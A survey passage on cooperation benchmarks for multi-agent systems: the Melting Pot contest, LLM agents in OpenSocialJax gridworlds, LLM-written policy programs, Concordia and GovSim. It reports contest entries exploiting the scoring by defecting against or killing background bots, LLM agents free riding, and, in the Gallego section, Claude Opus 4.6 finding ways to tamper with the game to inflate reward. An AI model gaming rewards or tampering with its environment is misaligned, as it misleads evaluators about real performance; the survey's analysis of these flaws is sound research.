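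AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, normalised returns against the published baselines, so an entry that beat all of them in a scenario scored above 1 there. The final score averages the scenarios within each game and then the four games. Eight teams finished above 1, which improves on the published results. When Trivedi and colleagues left out the highest and lowest quarters of the episodes, the scores moved closer together but the order of the teams stayed the same, so luck is unlikely to explain the ranking.

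### How the leading teams played

The first-place team, Marlshmallows, used no learning and wrote separate rules by hand for each game, according to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. In Clean Up, its agents first line up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others in the line only eat. A cleaner also goes to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen two or three other players in the water, so the team's agents leave the cleaning to strangers when enough of them are willing to do it.

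These rules avoid Melting Pot's penalty for fixed specialists because identical copies of one program can divide up the roles after the episode starts. Leibo and colleagues didn't quite intend this, since the division starts from a place in a line that strangers don't know about.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Marlshmallows agents prefer red objects, which stand for defection. Once they have two objects of one colour, they play the nearest available partner, whatever it has done before. Hand-written rules can be less selfish than this. Team monkey_king's agents start by cooperating and defect only after others have repeatedly defected against them.

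Other leading teams used standard learning algorithms but changed the rewards. In Clean Up, whenever any agent ate an apple, Team Tess-v1 rewarded the agents that had cleaned in the last ten steps, so that they benefited from cleaning sooner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team rewarded agents for picking up cooperate objects and for using them. In Territory, it gave a reward of 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another agent. MeltingTeam trained its Clean Up agents on the group's average reward, with a small bonus for cleaning.

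A third approach, value decomposition, helps agents that share a reward work out what each of them contributed. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, used it in an entry that they say came second. Each agent $i$ learns its own value function $Q_i$, and training fits the sum of these functions to the team's total return:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a)=\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,a_i)$$

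Here $\tau_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done so far, and $a_i$ is its next action. The sum is largest when every term is largest, so each agent can choose the action with its own highest value without knowing what the others see. Qin and colleagues added simple scripted players during training, such as one selfish player alongside four learning agents in Clean Up, to stop the agents from relying only on one another. The entry did well in Clean Up and Territory but poorly in Allelopathic Harvest, because the team had mixed up red and blue in its code and found the mistake only on the last day.

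### Cooperating only with teammates

Qin and colleagues wanted their agents to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to cooperate less with the bots, or even defect against them. MeltingTeam also thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against bots. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone only because they couldn't easily tell the two groups apart.

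The score rewards this strategy. Suppose half of a focal agent's encounters are with other focal agents and half are with bots that always cooperate, and the payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier.

| Focal agents' strategy | Average focal payoff | Bot's payoff when it meets a focal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3 | 3 |
| Defect against everyone | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate only with focal agents | 4 | 0 |

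Focal agents raise their score by a third by defecting only against the bots, which get nothing from these encounters. Three of the six public scenarios for this game penalize this, because the focal agents visit bots that defect for the rest of the episode after a set number of defections (one to three).

To treat strangers differently, agents first have to recognise their teammates. The contest allowed no communication except through actions in the game, so teams programmed their agents to identify each other by their actions. At the start of Territory, Marlshmallows agents turn around and fire paint in a fixed sequence, and they treat a neighbour as a stranger if it doesn't do the same. When two players first see each other later, each must fire paint as a greeting. An agent has only eight others to greet, so the program treats any player seen firing more than eight times as a stranger.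 Qin and colleagues' agents recognised each other by first painting only the middle of each wall.

Agents can use the same trick to get unfamiliar bots to do the work. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots clean if a focal agent starts cleaning. One entry's agents identified each other by forming a line, got the bots to start cleaning, and then went to eat apples.

The clearest harm occurred in Territory. Trivedi and colleagues describe two focal agents that worked together to kill the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully. Killing a background agent can raise the score. Suppose eight focal agents and one background agent each own a room that yields 100. The focal agents kill the background agent and take its room, but destroy walls worth 20 in the process.

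| | Bot survives | Focal agents kill the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Focal per-capita return | 100 | 110 |
| Bot's return | 100 | 0 |
| Total return of all nine | 900 | 880 |

The score rises by 10 per cent even though the whole group is worse off. The focal agents in this example cooperate with each other, since they recognise each other, avoid fighting and share what they take. But they don't cooperate with the stranger, and Melting Pot was meant to test cooperation with strangers.

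Trivedi and colleagues found that entries with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, especially when the entries used hand-written rules.

### What the organisers learned

Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons:

- Hand-written policies exploited the focal score more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't take advantage of the difference between focal agents and bots, and they hadn't considered that people might write rules to do so.
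- Averaging across games let teams win by doing very well in a few of them. The top two teams did much worse in some games than in others. The held-out scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones.
- Several measures of social welfare would have done more to discourage antisocial behaviour.

The difference between learned and hand-written policies may depend partly on what the designers wanted. Tess-v1 used reinforcement learning but rewarded its agents for killing in Territory, and Qin and colleagues combined learning with hand-written strategies for spotting strangers. A team that uses a learning algorithm can still exploit the score by building that goal into the rewards.

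The winner's results support the second lesson. The winner had the lowest estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma among the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues analysed in more detail. This fits a policy that prefers to defect, since many bots in that game retaliate. Defection seems to have lowered the winner's focal score there, but the winner made up for it in other games.

### Inferring abilities from scores

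*Beyond the high score* tries to work out which social abilities the entries had. It uses Measurement Layouts, a statistical method that compares an entry's scores with each scenario's demands. For every held-out scenario, the organisers had marked each of 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, as present or absent.

The analysis drops three labels because each always appeared in the same scenarios as another label. It drops six more because scores were not lower in scenarios with those demands. The remaining seven are reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, prosocial newcomers and being a visitor. For scenario $i$ and demand $j$, the model is

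$$\lambda_{ij}=(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j,\qquad \Lambda_i=\prod_j\lambda_{ij}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario has the demand and 0 if it doesn't. The ability $\theta_j$ is the estimated probability that the entry can meet the demand, and the base chance $\rho$ replaces it when the demand is absent. The expected score $\Lambda_i$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the product of all seven factors, so a high ability to meet one demand doesn't make up for a low ability to meet another. Fitting the model means finding the values of $\rho$ and $\theta_j$ that best explain each entry's scores.

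The table uses the published estimates for one submission from the winning team and one from the team labelled fourth. The last two rows follow from the formula.

| | Team 1 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Visitor ability | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Expected score with none of the seven demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score if only reciprocity is required | 0.14 | 0.23 |

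Team 1 leads when a scenario has none of the demands, but is well behind when one requires reciprocity. Higher-scoring entries generally had a higher base chance, but some lower-scoring ones did better on reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers. *Beyond the high score* concludes that leading teams, including some that used learning, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra benefit.

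The base chance $\rho$ is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Many of the demands appear in only a few scenarios, so $\rho$ appears in most of the factors and largely reflects how well an entry did overall. We would therefore expect the highest-scoring entries to have a high base chance. The reciprocity estimates are more informative, because they show that a top entry can be worse than its rivals at a specific social skill.

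The model also predicts scores less accurately than black-box methods, which make predictions without estimating abilities. In the organisers' own analysis of eight entries, an earlier layout had a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.012 for XGBoost, a standard black-box method. Predicting each entry's average score gave an error of 0.042. In the later analysis, XGBoost and a second black-box method were only slightly more accurate than the layouts. But for several entries, neither kind of model predicted scores well. *Beyond the high score* leaves an entry out of its ability profiles if the layout explained no more than a quarter of the variation in its scores.

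These comparisons are weak evidence of how well the model would predict results in a new scenario. For most entries, the later analysis divided each scenario's 80 episodes into 16 groups of five, which gave 816 data points, and used 653 of them to fit the model. Since 653 isn't a multiple of 16, the split can't have kept every scenario whole. Most of the test points therefore probably came from scenarios that were also used to fit the model.

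The labels for time pressure, partner choice and ostracism always appear together, so the model can't separate their effects on scores. The same is true of teaching and sanctioning. The analysis also doesn't account for differences between the four games, so an entry that is simply bad at one game may seem to lack a social ability that the game often requires.

A more basic problem is that the method infers abilities from focal returns. An agent can therefore get a high "visitor" ability by exploiting the population it visits, or seem good at dealing with newcomers by killing one and taking its territory. The method can show which demands reduce an entry's score, but not harm that the score leaves out.

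### Would a different score work better?

Agapiou and colleagues defend the focal score as clear, rigorous and usable in every game, unlike total return, which is uninformative in zero-sum games. This is a good reason to use it when comparing algorithms across the whole suite, but a weaker defence of the contest's ranking, because none of the contest's four games is zero-sum.

Even in those games, total return alone would have been a poor replacement. In visitor scenarios, most of the players are bots, so the total may depend more on them than on the agents under test. The total can also give focal agents a high score for spending the whole episode cleaning a river while free riders eat all the apples. The contest's definition requires agents both to achieve their own goals and to promote social welfare, so testing for it takes at least two measures.

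Ranking teams separately in each game would prevent a very high score in one game from making up for poor results elsewhere. Suppose one team scores 2.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 in the four games, and another scores 1.1 in each. The first team has the higher average, 1.15 to 1.1, but the second did better in three of the four games, so separate rankings would favour it. Killing the bot in Territory would still improve a team's rank in that game, however.

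Background return would measure that harm directly, but a standard for it is hard to set. Some Territory scenarios use aggressive bots, and agents that defend themselves will lower the bots' returns. The organisers also wanted agents to punish defectors, which lowers the bots' returns too. A fairer test would compare the bots' returns with what they earn alongside a reference population known to behave well, and allow for scenarios where the bots attack first, but somebody would have to build and check that population for every scenario.

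Trivedi and colleagues also mention two other measures of social welfare. Rawlsian welfare is the return of the worst-off player, and Nash welfare is the product of all players' returns. In the Territory example above, killing the bot lowers the total return by only about 2 per cent but reduces both of these measures to zero.

These measures fail in other scenarios. In one public Territory scenario, the only bot does nothing and earns nothing, so both measures are zero however well the focal agents behave. Nash welfare also stops making sense when returns are negative, as they can be in Allelopathic Harvest, where agents lose points when they are zapped. The organisers would have to choose suitable measures for each scenario, and if teams knew which measures counted towards the ranking, they could look for ways to exploit them too.

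## Do language models do better in the same gridworlds?

Reinforcement learners in Clean Up have to discover by trial and error that cleaning makes apples grow, and selfish ones often never do. A language model can read this in the instructions instead of having to discover it, but each agent is still better off if somebody else does the cleaning.

### Turning a game into text

Melting Pot gives agents images, so researchers who want to test a language model write software, called a harness, that describes what an agent can see. The harness sends this description to the model as a prompt and turns the reply into a move. The model's weights usually stay fixed during play, so an agent can use what it has learned in the game only if the harness includes it in the next prompt.

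*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Commons Harvest. The researchers first sent the map as a grid of symbols. The models struggled to work out where things were, so they were given sentences with each object's coordinates instead. The researchers also let agents choose multi-step actions, such as walking to a certain spot, rather than single steps.

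Three agents played together in ten simulations for each set of instructions. Agents told to be cooperative earned the least, and agents with no instructions about personality earned the most. The cooperative agents rarely attacked anyone, although an attack is the only way to stop a neighbour from stripping a tree. All the groups went for the last apple on a tree about equally often. Telling agents to cooperate seems to have made them more peaceful but no better at looking after the trees.

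Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, worked on the problem of unfamiliar partners. Their agent asks a language model to guess a co-player's strategy in words, for example "always defects", and then to predict what the co-player will do next if the guess is right. Each guess has a value $V$, which changes after every prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The agent treats a guess as confirmed once $V$ reaches 0.7. If $V$ starts at 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which bring $V$ to 0.76. One wrong prediction then cuts $V$ to 0.23, so the agent quickly drops a guess when its partner changes strategy.

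Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 of Melting Pot's scenarios, drawn from a cooking game, two versions of rock, paper, scissors and a Prisoner's Dilemma. They report that it beat reinforcement learners in three of the four games, but elsewhere in the paper they claim all four. Each result averages only five episodes. The agent is probably good at working out how strangers behave, but it can use this skill to exploit them as well as cooperate with them.

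### Hidden rules and repeated trials

OpenSocialJax, from October 2026, tests much newer models in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest whose rules the players have to work out. Guo and colleagues wanted to see whether models could learn how an unfamiliar world works while adapting to one another.

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five hues and three shades. Agents must turn dark waste into medium waste, then into light waste, before they can clear it. They make tools by picking up two parts, and the order matters, so four kinds of part give 16 possible pairs. Seven pairs make working tools, each with a different effect, and the other nine do nothing. This gives $16!/9!$, or about 58 million, possible sets of rules.

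In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and ripen in three stages. For each colour, one hidden rule orders the stages by value and another orders them by how quickly apples regrow after being picked. Each rule has six possible orderings, so two rules for each of five colours give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, combinations.

Teams of five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps in the same world, and cannot communicate. At each step, an agent's prompt contains:

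- a text map of the 11 by 11 squares in view, and the available moves
- a record of what its own tools or apples have done
- its last 15 steps and what it has seen others do
- summaries of earlier trials, and its own notes

The model outputs one move and at most one change to its notes. After each trial, it condenses the notes into a short list of lessons for the next trial.

The main experiment used teams of five copies of the same model. The eight models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each played both games with three random seeds, and each seed produced one world. The experiment probably used so few seeds because a single episode can take 10,000 queries.

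The prompts leave out the details but make the dilemma clear, stating that only an agent's own apples count towards its score, that cleaning helps everyone, and that a patch eaten bare never grows back. An agent that free rides is therefore following its instructions, much as a selfish reinforcement learner pursues its own reward.

### Who cleaned the river

The agents quickly learned to use the tools. GPT-6 Sol's teams ate their first apple at about step 145 on average in the first trial and about step 74 in later trials. For Claude's teams, the average fell from step 157 to step 47. The selfish reinforcement learners in SocialJax's ordinary Clean Up earned nothing, though they had no written explanation of the game.

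Guo and colleagues then measured how widely each team shared the cleaning. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste cleared, the effective number of cleaners is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does all the cleaning. If one agent does 60 per cent of it and the others do 10 per cent each, it is 2.5.

This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning how to use the tools. A fall can mean that agents are free riding or that they have divided up the work. The total amount of cleaning helps distinguish the two. Claude and Gemma teams kept cleaning a lot, and their returns held steady or rose. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free riding.

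The agents' notes support this reading. After the second trial in one world, a GPT-6 Luna agent wrote that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. Another agent on its team, a copy of the same model with the same instructions, had cleared 49 squares of waste and eaten nothing.

After its second trial, a GPT-6 Sol agent noted that three teammates had done the cleaning and decided to let them continue while it harvested. By step 116 of the third trial, no apples were in sight and all four teammates were in the orchard with it. It then left to check the river.

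Guo and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge what produces their apples. An agent sees its own harvest but not how much its teammates' cleaning contributed, so it attributes a good trial to harvesting.

### Why the orchards ran out

In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Most did so early and didn't improve with experience. Claude's teams kept their orchards alive much longer, but they did best in the second trial and then got worse.

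| Model | Hidden payoffs known by the end | Points per apple | Apples per agent (approximate) | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 0.84 | 16 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 0.73 | 14 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 0.69 | 13 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 0.66 | 13 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 0.62 | 14 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 0.63 | 14 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 0.61 | 14 | 8.4 |
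| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 0.61 | 14 | 8.3 |

Knowing the payoffs made surprisingly little difference. DeepSeek agents knew as much about the payoffs as Claude agents did, but they ate more than half of their apples before the apples reached their most valuable stage, presumably because another agent might eat an apple while it ripened.

The column for apples eaten is the return divided by the points per apple. It suggests that Claude's lead came at least as much from picking apples at the right time as from picking more of them. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because an apple left to ripen also helps its neighbours regrow.

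The agents competing for apples were all copies of Claude, and they understood the need for restraint and initially intended to show it. After its first trial, one agent resolved never to take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, however, almost all of them concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

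### One cooperator in a mixed team

Guo and colleagues also put five different models on one team: Claude, GPT-6 Sol, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B. In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after identifying a teammate that never did. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most.

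In OpenHarvest, Claude's advantage disappeared. The mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as teams of the other models did, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude wrote in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and it stopped leaving apples to regrow. In one world it tried zapping the agent that took the most apples, without success. An agent that is zapped in this game loses no points, only 12 steps and the time it takes to walk back.

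The two games differ in what one agent can achieve alone. When an agent cleans a stretch of river, the others benefit and can't easily undo the work, but when it leaves an apple on a tree, another agent can take it.

The two games also differ in their incentives. To check that the games were dilemmas, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents always did better. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than an agent in a team of five selfish agents, because few apples grew without a cooperator. Claude's cleaning in the mixed team may therefore have been a sensible response to teammates that wouldn't clean, so it isn't clear evidence of altruism.

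### How much three seeds can show

The best-supported result is that the models exhausted the orchards. For any one model, failing in all three worlds is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with succeeding in up to 63 per cent of all worlds. But eight models failed in the same three worlds, in all five trials, so bad luck with one model can't explain the result, though the three worlds could have been unusually harsh.

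It is a little less certain that the group of cleaners narrowed. If each model were as likely to go up as down, at least seven of the eight would go down about 3.5 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because all eight played in the same worlds, which could have pushed them the same way. The notes make the free-riding explanation more credible, since they went into later prompts and could affect what agents did, but the published notes are a selection.

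The evidence for the mixed-team result is the weakest. It comes from one combination of models in three worlds, with no comparison team that replaced Claude with another model. We can't tell whether any cooperative agent would have had the same effect or whether it depended on Claude's skill with the tools. The ranking of the models should also be treated with caution because their settings differed. For example, DeepSeek played with its reasoning switched off.

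### Training small models to play

A language model can also learn the game through reinforcement learning, but small ones start badly. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, tested Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on Melting Pot's Clean Up. Before training, it fired the cleaning beam in 95.8 per cent of its moves and never turned to face the dirt. Training it on single moves raised the share of moves spent firing the beam to 98.4 per cent.

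Mao and Perrault made two changes. They gave each agent a menu of things it could usefully do at that moment, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and let ordinary software work out the steps. They also gave each of the seven agents its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the shared model. Training compares several episodes and gives every agent's choices in episode $k$ the same score:

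$$\hat A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_k$ is the team's total reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across the episodes. If every episode earns zero, there is nothing to learn from, which is why training on single moves failed.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Apples in Clean Up | Apples in Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single moves | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, menu | 0 | 77 |
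| Trained, single moves | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, menu, one shared adapter | 0.1 | 90 |
| Trained, menu, separate adapters | 93 | 96 |

Separate adapters mattered in Clean Up because they let agents take on different roles. In the run that Mao and Perrault examined, three agents ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. Their total of about 175 apples is nearly twice the table's average, so the run doesn't look typical. The table's results come from one training run per version. Over five runs with each of four small models, the average number of apples in Clean Up ranged from 60 to 106.

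In Commons Harvest, the menu alone produced most of the score. Training had a clearer effect on the trees than on the score. Untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents still had about 2.5 left at step 400. Mao and Perrault describe this as restraint with almost no change in reward, but the harvest in the same test rose from 77 apples to 98, a gain of about 27%.

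They found the opposite mismatch in a cooking game where either cook could make soup alone. One cook waited in 72 per cent of its decisions and neither ever handed the other anything, yet the pair scored well, so a rising score does not show that both partners are contributing.

Like CoDreamer's agents, these train on the team's total reward, so they don't face a social dilemma. They also learn fixed roles, which lower scores in Melting Pot's scenarios, and Mao and Perrault tested them only with their training partners.

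### Programs written by a language model

A language model can write a program that plays the whole game instead of choosing each move itself. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had a model write a Python function that controlled all ten agents in Clean Up. The model then saw how the function had performed and revised it three times.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's first programs earned the group an average reward of 0.45 per step. Revisions based only on the average reward raised this to 1.79. When the model also saw efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the measures that Perolat and colleagues proposed, the average reached 2.75. Gallego explains that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same average reward. Low sustainability suggests too few cleaners and low equality suggests too many, so the model can use the extra measures to work out which way to correct the program. The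 averages come from three runs each, and the ranges for the two kinds of feedback overlap (1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone, 1.44 to 3.49 with the extra measures).

A simple reinforcement learner scored −0.16, but the comparison favors the programs, which can see the entire map, including every agent's position, and can call ready-made functions for finding paths. Using programs also makes a new kind of cheating possible. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five ways to tamper with the game itself. Some raised the reward up to 59-fold while also improving the measures of social welfare.

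A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), let a coding agent redesign the whole procedure, including the prompts, the feedback and the helper functions. The coding agent's goal was the group's total reward in some runs and the return of the worst-off agent in others. The table gives averages over two runs for each goal in Clean Up, with Gemini writing the programs.

| Procedure | Group reward per step | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
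|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Redesigned for the group's total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Redesigned for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

With ten agents and 1,000 steps, a group reward of 3.20 means an average return of 320 per agent. The worst-off agent's return was −211, because each firing of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from an agent's return and the same agents always cleaned. When the goal was to maximise the worst-off agent's return, the redesigned procedure usually included an instruction for Gemini to rotate the cleaning duty, and the group reward fell by only about 1 per cent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs, the group reward fell further, from 3.12 to 2.57. Across both models, all four runs with this goal produced some mechanism for fairness, while none of the four runs that maximised the total reward did.

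This is good scheduling, but the program's author doesn't face the original dilemma. In the river example with five agents, a selfish agent compares the 6 apples it gets by cleaning with the 8 it gets by free riding while the others clean. An author who writes one program for all five and wants the most apples overall compares totals of 30 and 24, so has everyone clean. No agent can change its own code to gain 2 apples at the others' expense. Gallego likewise describes the result as joint optimisation, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

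The OpenSocialJax teams were also identical copies, but the model was asked each time for the move that would help one agent's own score, so the temptation remained. Gallego's version would have it too if one agent ran different code, written to maximise its own return, alongside nine copies of the rotation program. If the nine kept to their schedule, the tenth could skip its turns and eat.

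## What do tests in natural language add?

In a gridworld, an agent that wants its neighbours to leave some apples on the tree can set an example or fire a beam at them. The language models in OpenSocialJax could argue for restraint, but only in their private notes. Tests in natural language let agents propose a limit, promise to keep to it, and complain when somebody breaks it, as people in the same position would. These tests are also harder to score, because software can't detect whether an argument persuaded anyone as easily as it can count apples.

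### Concordia and its contest

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, deals with this by using a game master, as in a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent writes in ordinary sentences what it is trying to do. The game master, itself a language model, decides what happens and tells each agent what that agent observes. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that used Concordia at the 2024 NeurIPS conference.

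The contest took over Melting Pot's focal and background populations, as well as its resident and visitor modes. The background agents followed common human patterns, such as stubbornness, naive altruism and cooperating only with those who cooperate. There were five substrates:

- Pub Coordination: friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
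- Haggling: merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- Labor Collective Action: workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but those who keep working don't lose any pay.
- Reality Show: contestants talk, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or a Stag Hunt.
- State Formation: the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers happy with it.

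The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, such as prompts, memory and calculations. The organisers tested the agents in 14 scenarios the teams hadn't seen, with changes to the time, place and number of players.

The average score was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. The organisers also rated entries with Elo, the system used for chess players. The best entry got 1588 and the baseline 1477. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of that size means the stronger player should win about 65 per cent of the time.

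Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their estimated ability to persuade. The worst were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the contest's version of norm enforcement.

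These weaknesses may reflect Gemma 2 more than language models in general, since it sometimes failed to produce usable output. Some contestants also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, a sign of overfitting. In the final round, the five best entries and the baseline played one another. The leader from the first round came last on Elo, below the baseline, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. Success with the organisers' background agents was therefore a poor guide to how well an entry would do with other teams' agents.

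The contest again ranked agents by their own scores. Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, but they acknowledge that the tests also offered chances to exploit irrational partners. The Melting Pot organisers had relied on a similar design, and contestants found ways to score well without producing such gains.

### A shared lake

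*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests a single problem in more depth. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time, and over 12 months each agent catches 120 tons. If they empty it in the first month, they average 20 tons each. Small mistakes grow quickly. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons in the first month and everyone takes 10 from then on. The lake then starts the next six months with 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, so in the seventh month the agents want 50 tons from a lake that holds 36. To save the lake, they have to notice the shortfall and catch less.

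Two other versions use the same mathematics but tell a different story, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and the other about factory owners polluting a river. The table combines all three versions, with five runs of each per model.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent (best possible 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
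| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

These models are old, but the experiments on why groups failed are still useful. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from talking, overuse rose by about 22 per cent. In most conversations, agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. But these agreements were fragile. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

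Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the sentence included the sustainable amount, which agents would otherwise have had to calculate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moral reasoning from that of being given the right number.

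Arithmetic probably matters a great deal here. Models that were better at calculating sustainable catches in separate tests also kept the resource going for longer. If the other four agents reliably take 10 tons each, a fifth agent that wants the largest catch over the year should also take 10 until close to the end. The risk is that the others will overfish the lake first. This is a dilemma of fear more than greed, as defined earlier, so it resembles a Stag Hunt. Agents can therefore solve much of it through competence and trust, without giving anything up for the group.

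### Leaders and laws

In the original GovSim, all agents have equal rights and nobody is in charge. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) makes those rights unequal by letting one agent take everything left in the pool. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) add an elected leader in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. In each of six rounds, candidates with different social value orientations propose a policy, and the other agents vote. The winner leads the discussion, but every agent still decides its own catch.

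Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elections caught 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders and survived 129 per cent longer. On average, they also did better than groups with a fixed leader, but results varied widely. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total catch | Runs that lasted all six rounds | Equality |
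|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 0% | 0.78 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 90% | 0.97 |

A fixed prosocial leader did best on every measure. Its main effect must have been on the other seven agents, because it caught 4.9 units per round, only 1.35 below the sustainable share of 6.25, which is too little restraint to explain the result. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often got no votes. The comparison between elections and no leaders is less clear, because groups with elections also contain several candidates whose assigned motives affect their own catches.

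An elected leader can only recommend a limit, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents write binding laws as short Python programs. Software tests each law and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or exile a member. Each of the five agents needs 7 fish per round, and an agent that runs out of savings starves and leaves the game.

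Rehm tested eight models with five runs each. When the lake could feed everyone, 75 per cent of groups with laws completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without laws. This difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 fish per round, which is exactly enough for four agents but seven short of what five need. Laws barely helped there, with 2.5 per cent of groups succeeding compared with none.

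Exiling one agent early would have balanced the numbers, and Rehm counts that as success as long as nobody starves. Agents often proposed exile, but when the preview named who would be exiled, they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals. In a controlled test of one such law, 8 per cent of votes were in favour when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the preview showed no effect. Giving the group a reserve of 100 fish at the start raised success to 27.5 per cent, as did letting the models reason for longer. Groups with the reserve mostly redistributed fish and kept all five members, while every group that succeeded through longer reasoning removed somebody.

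### Hundreds of agents without a conversation

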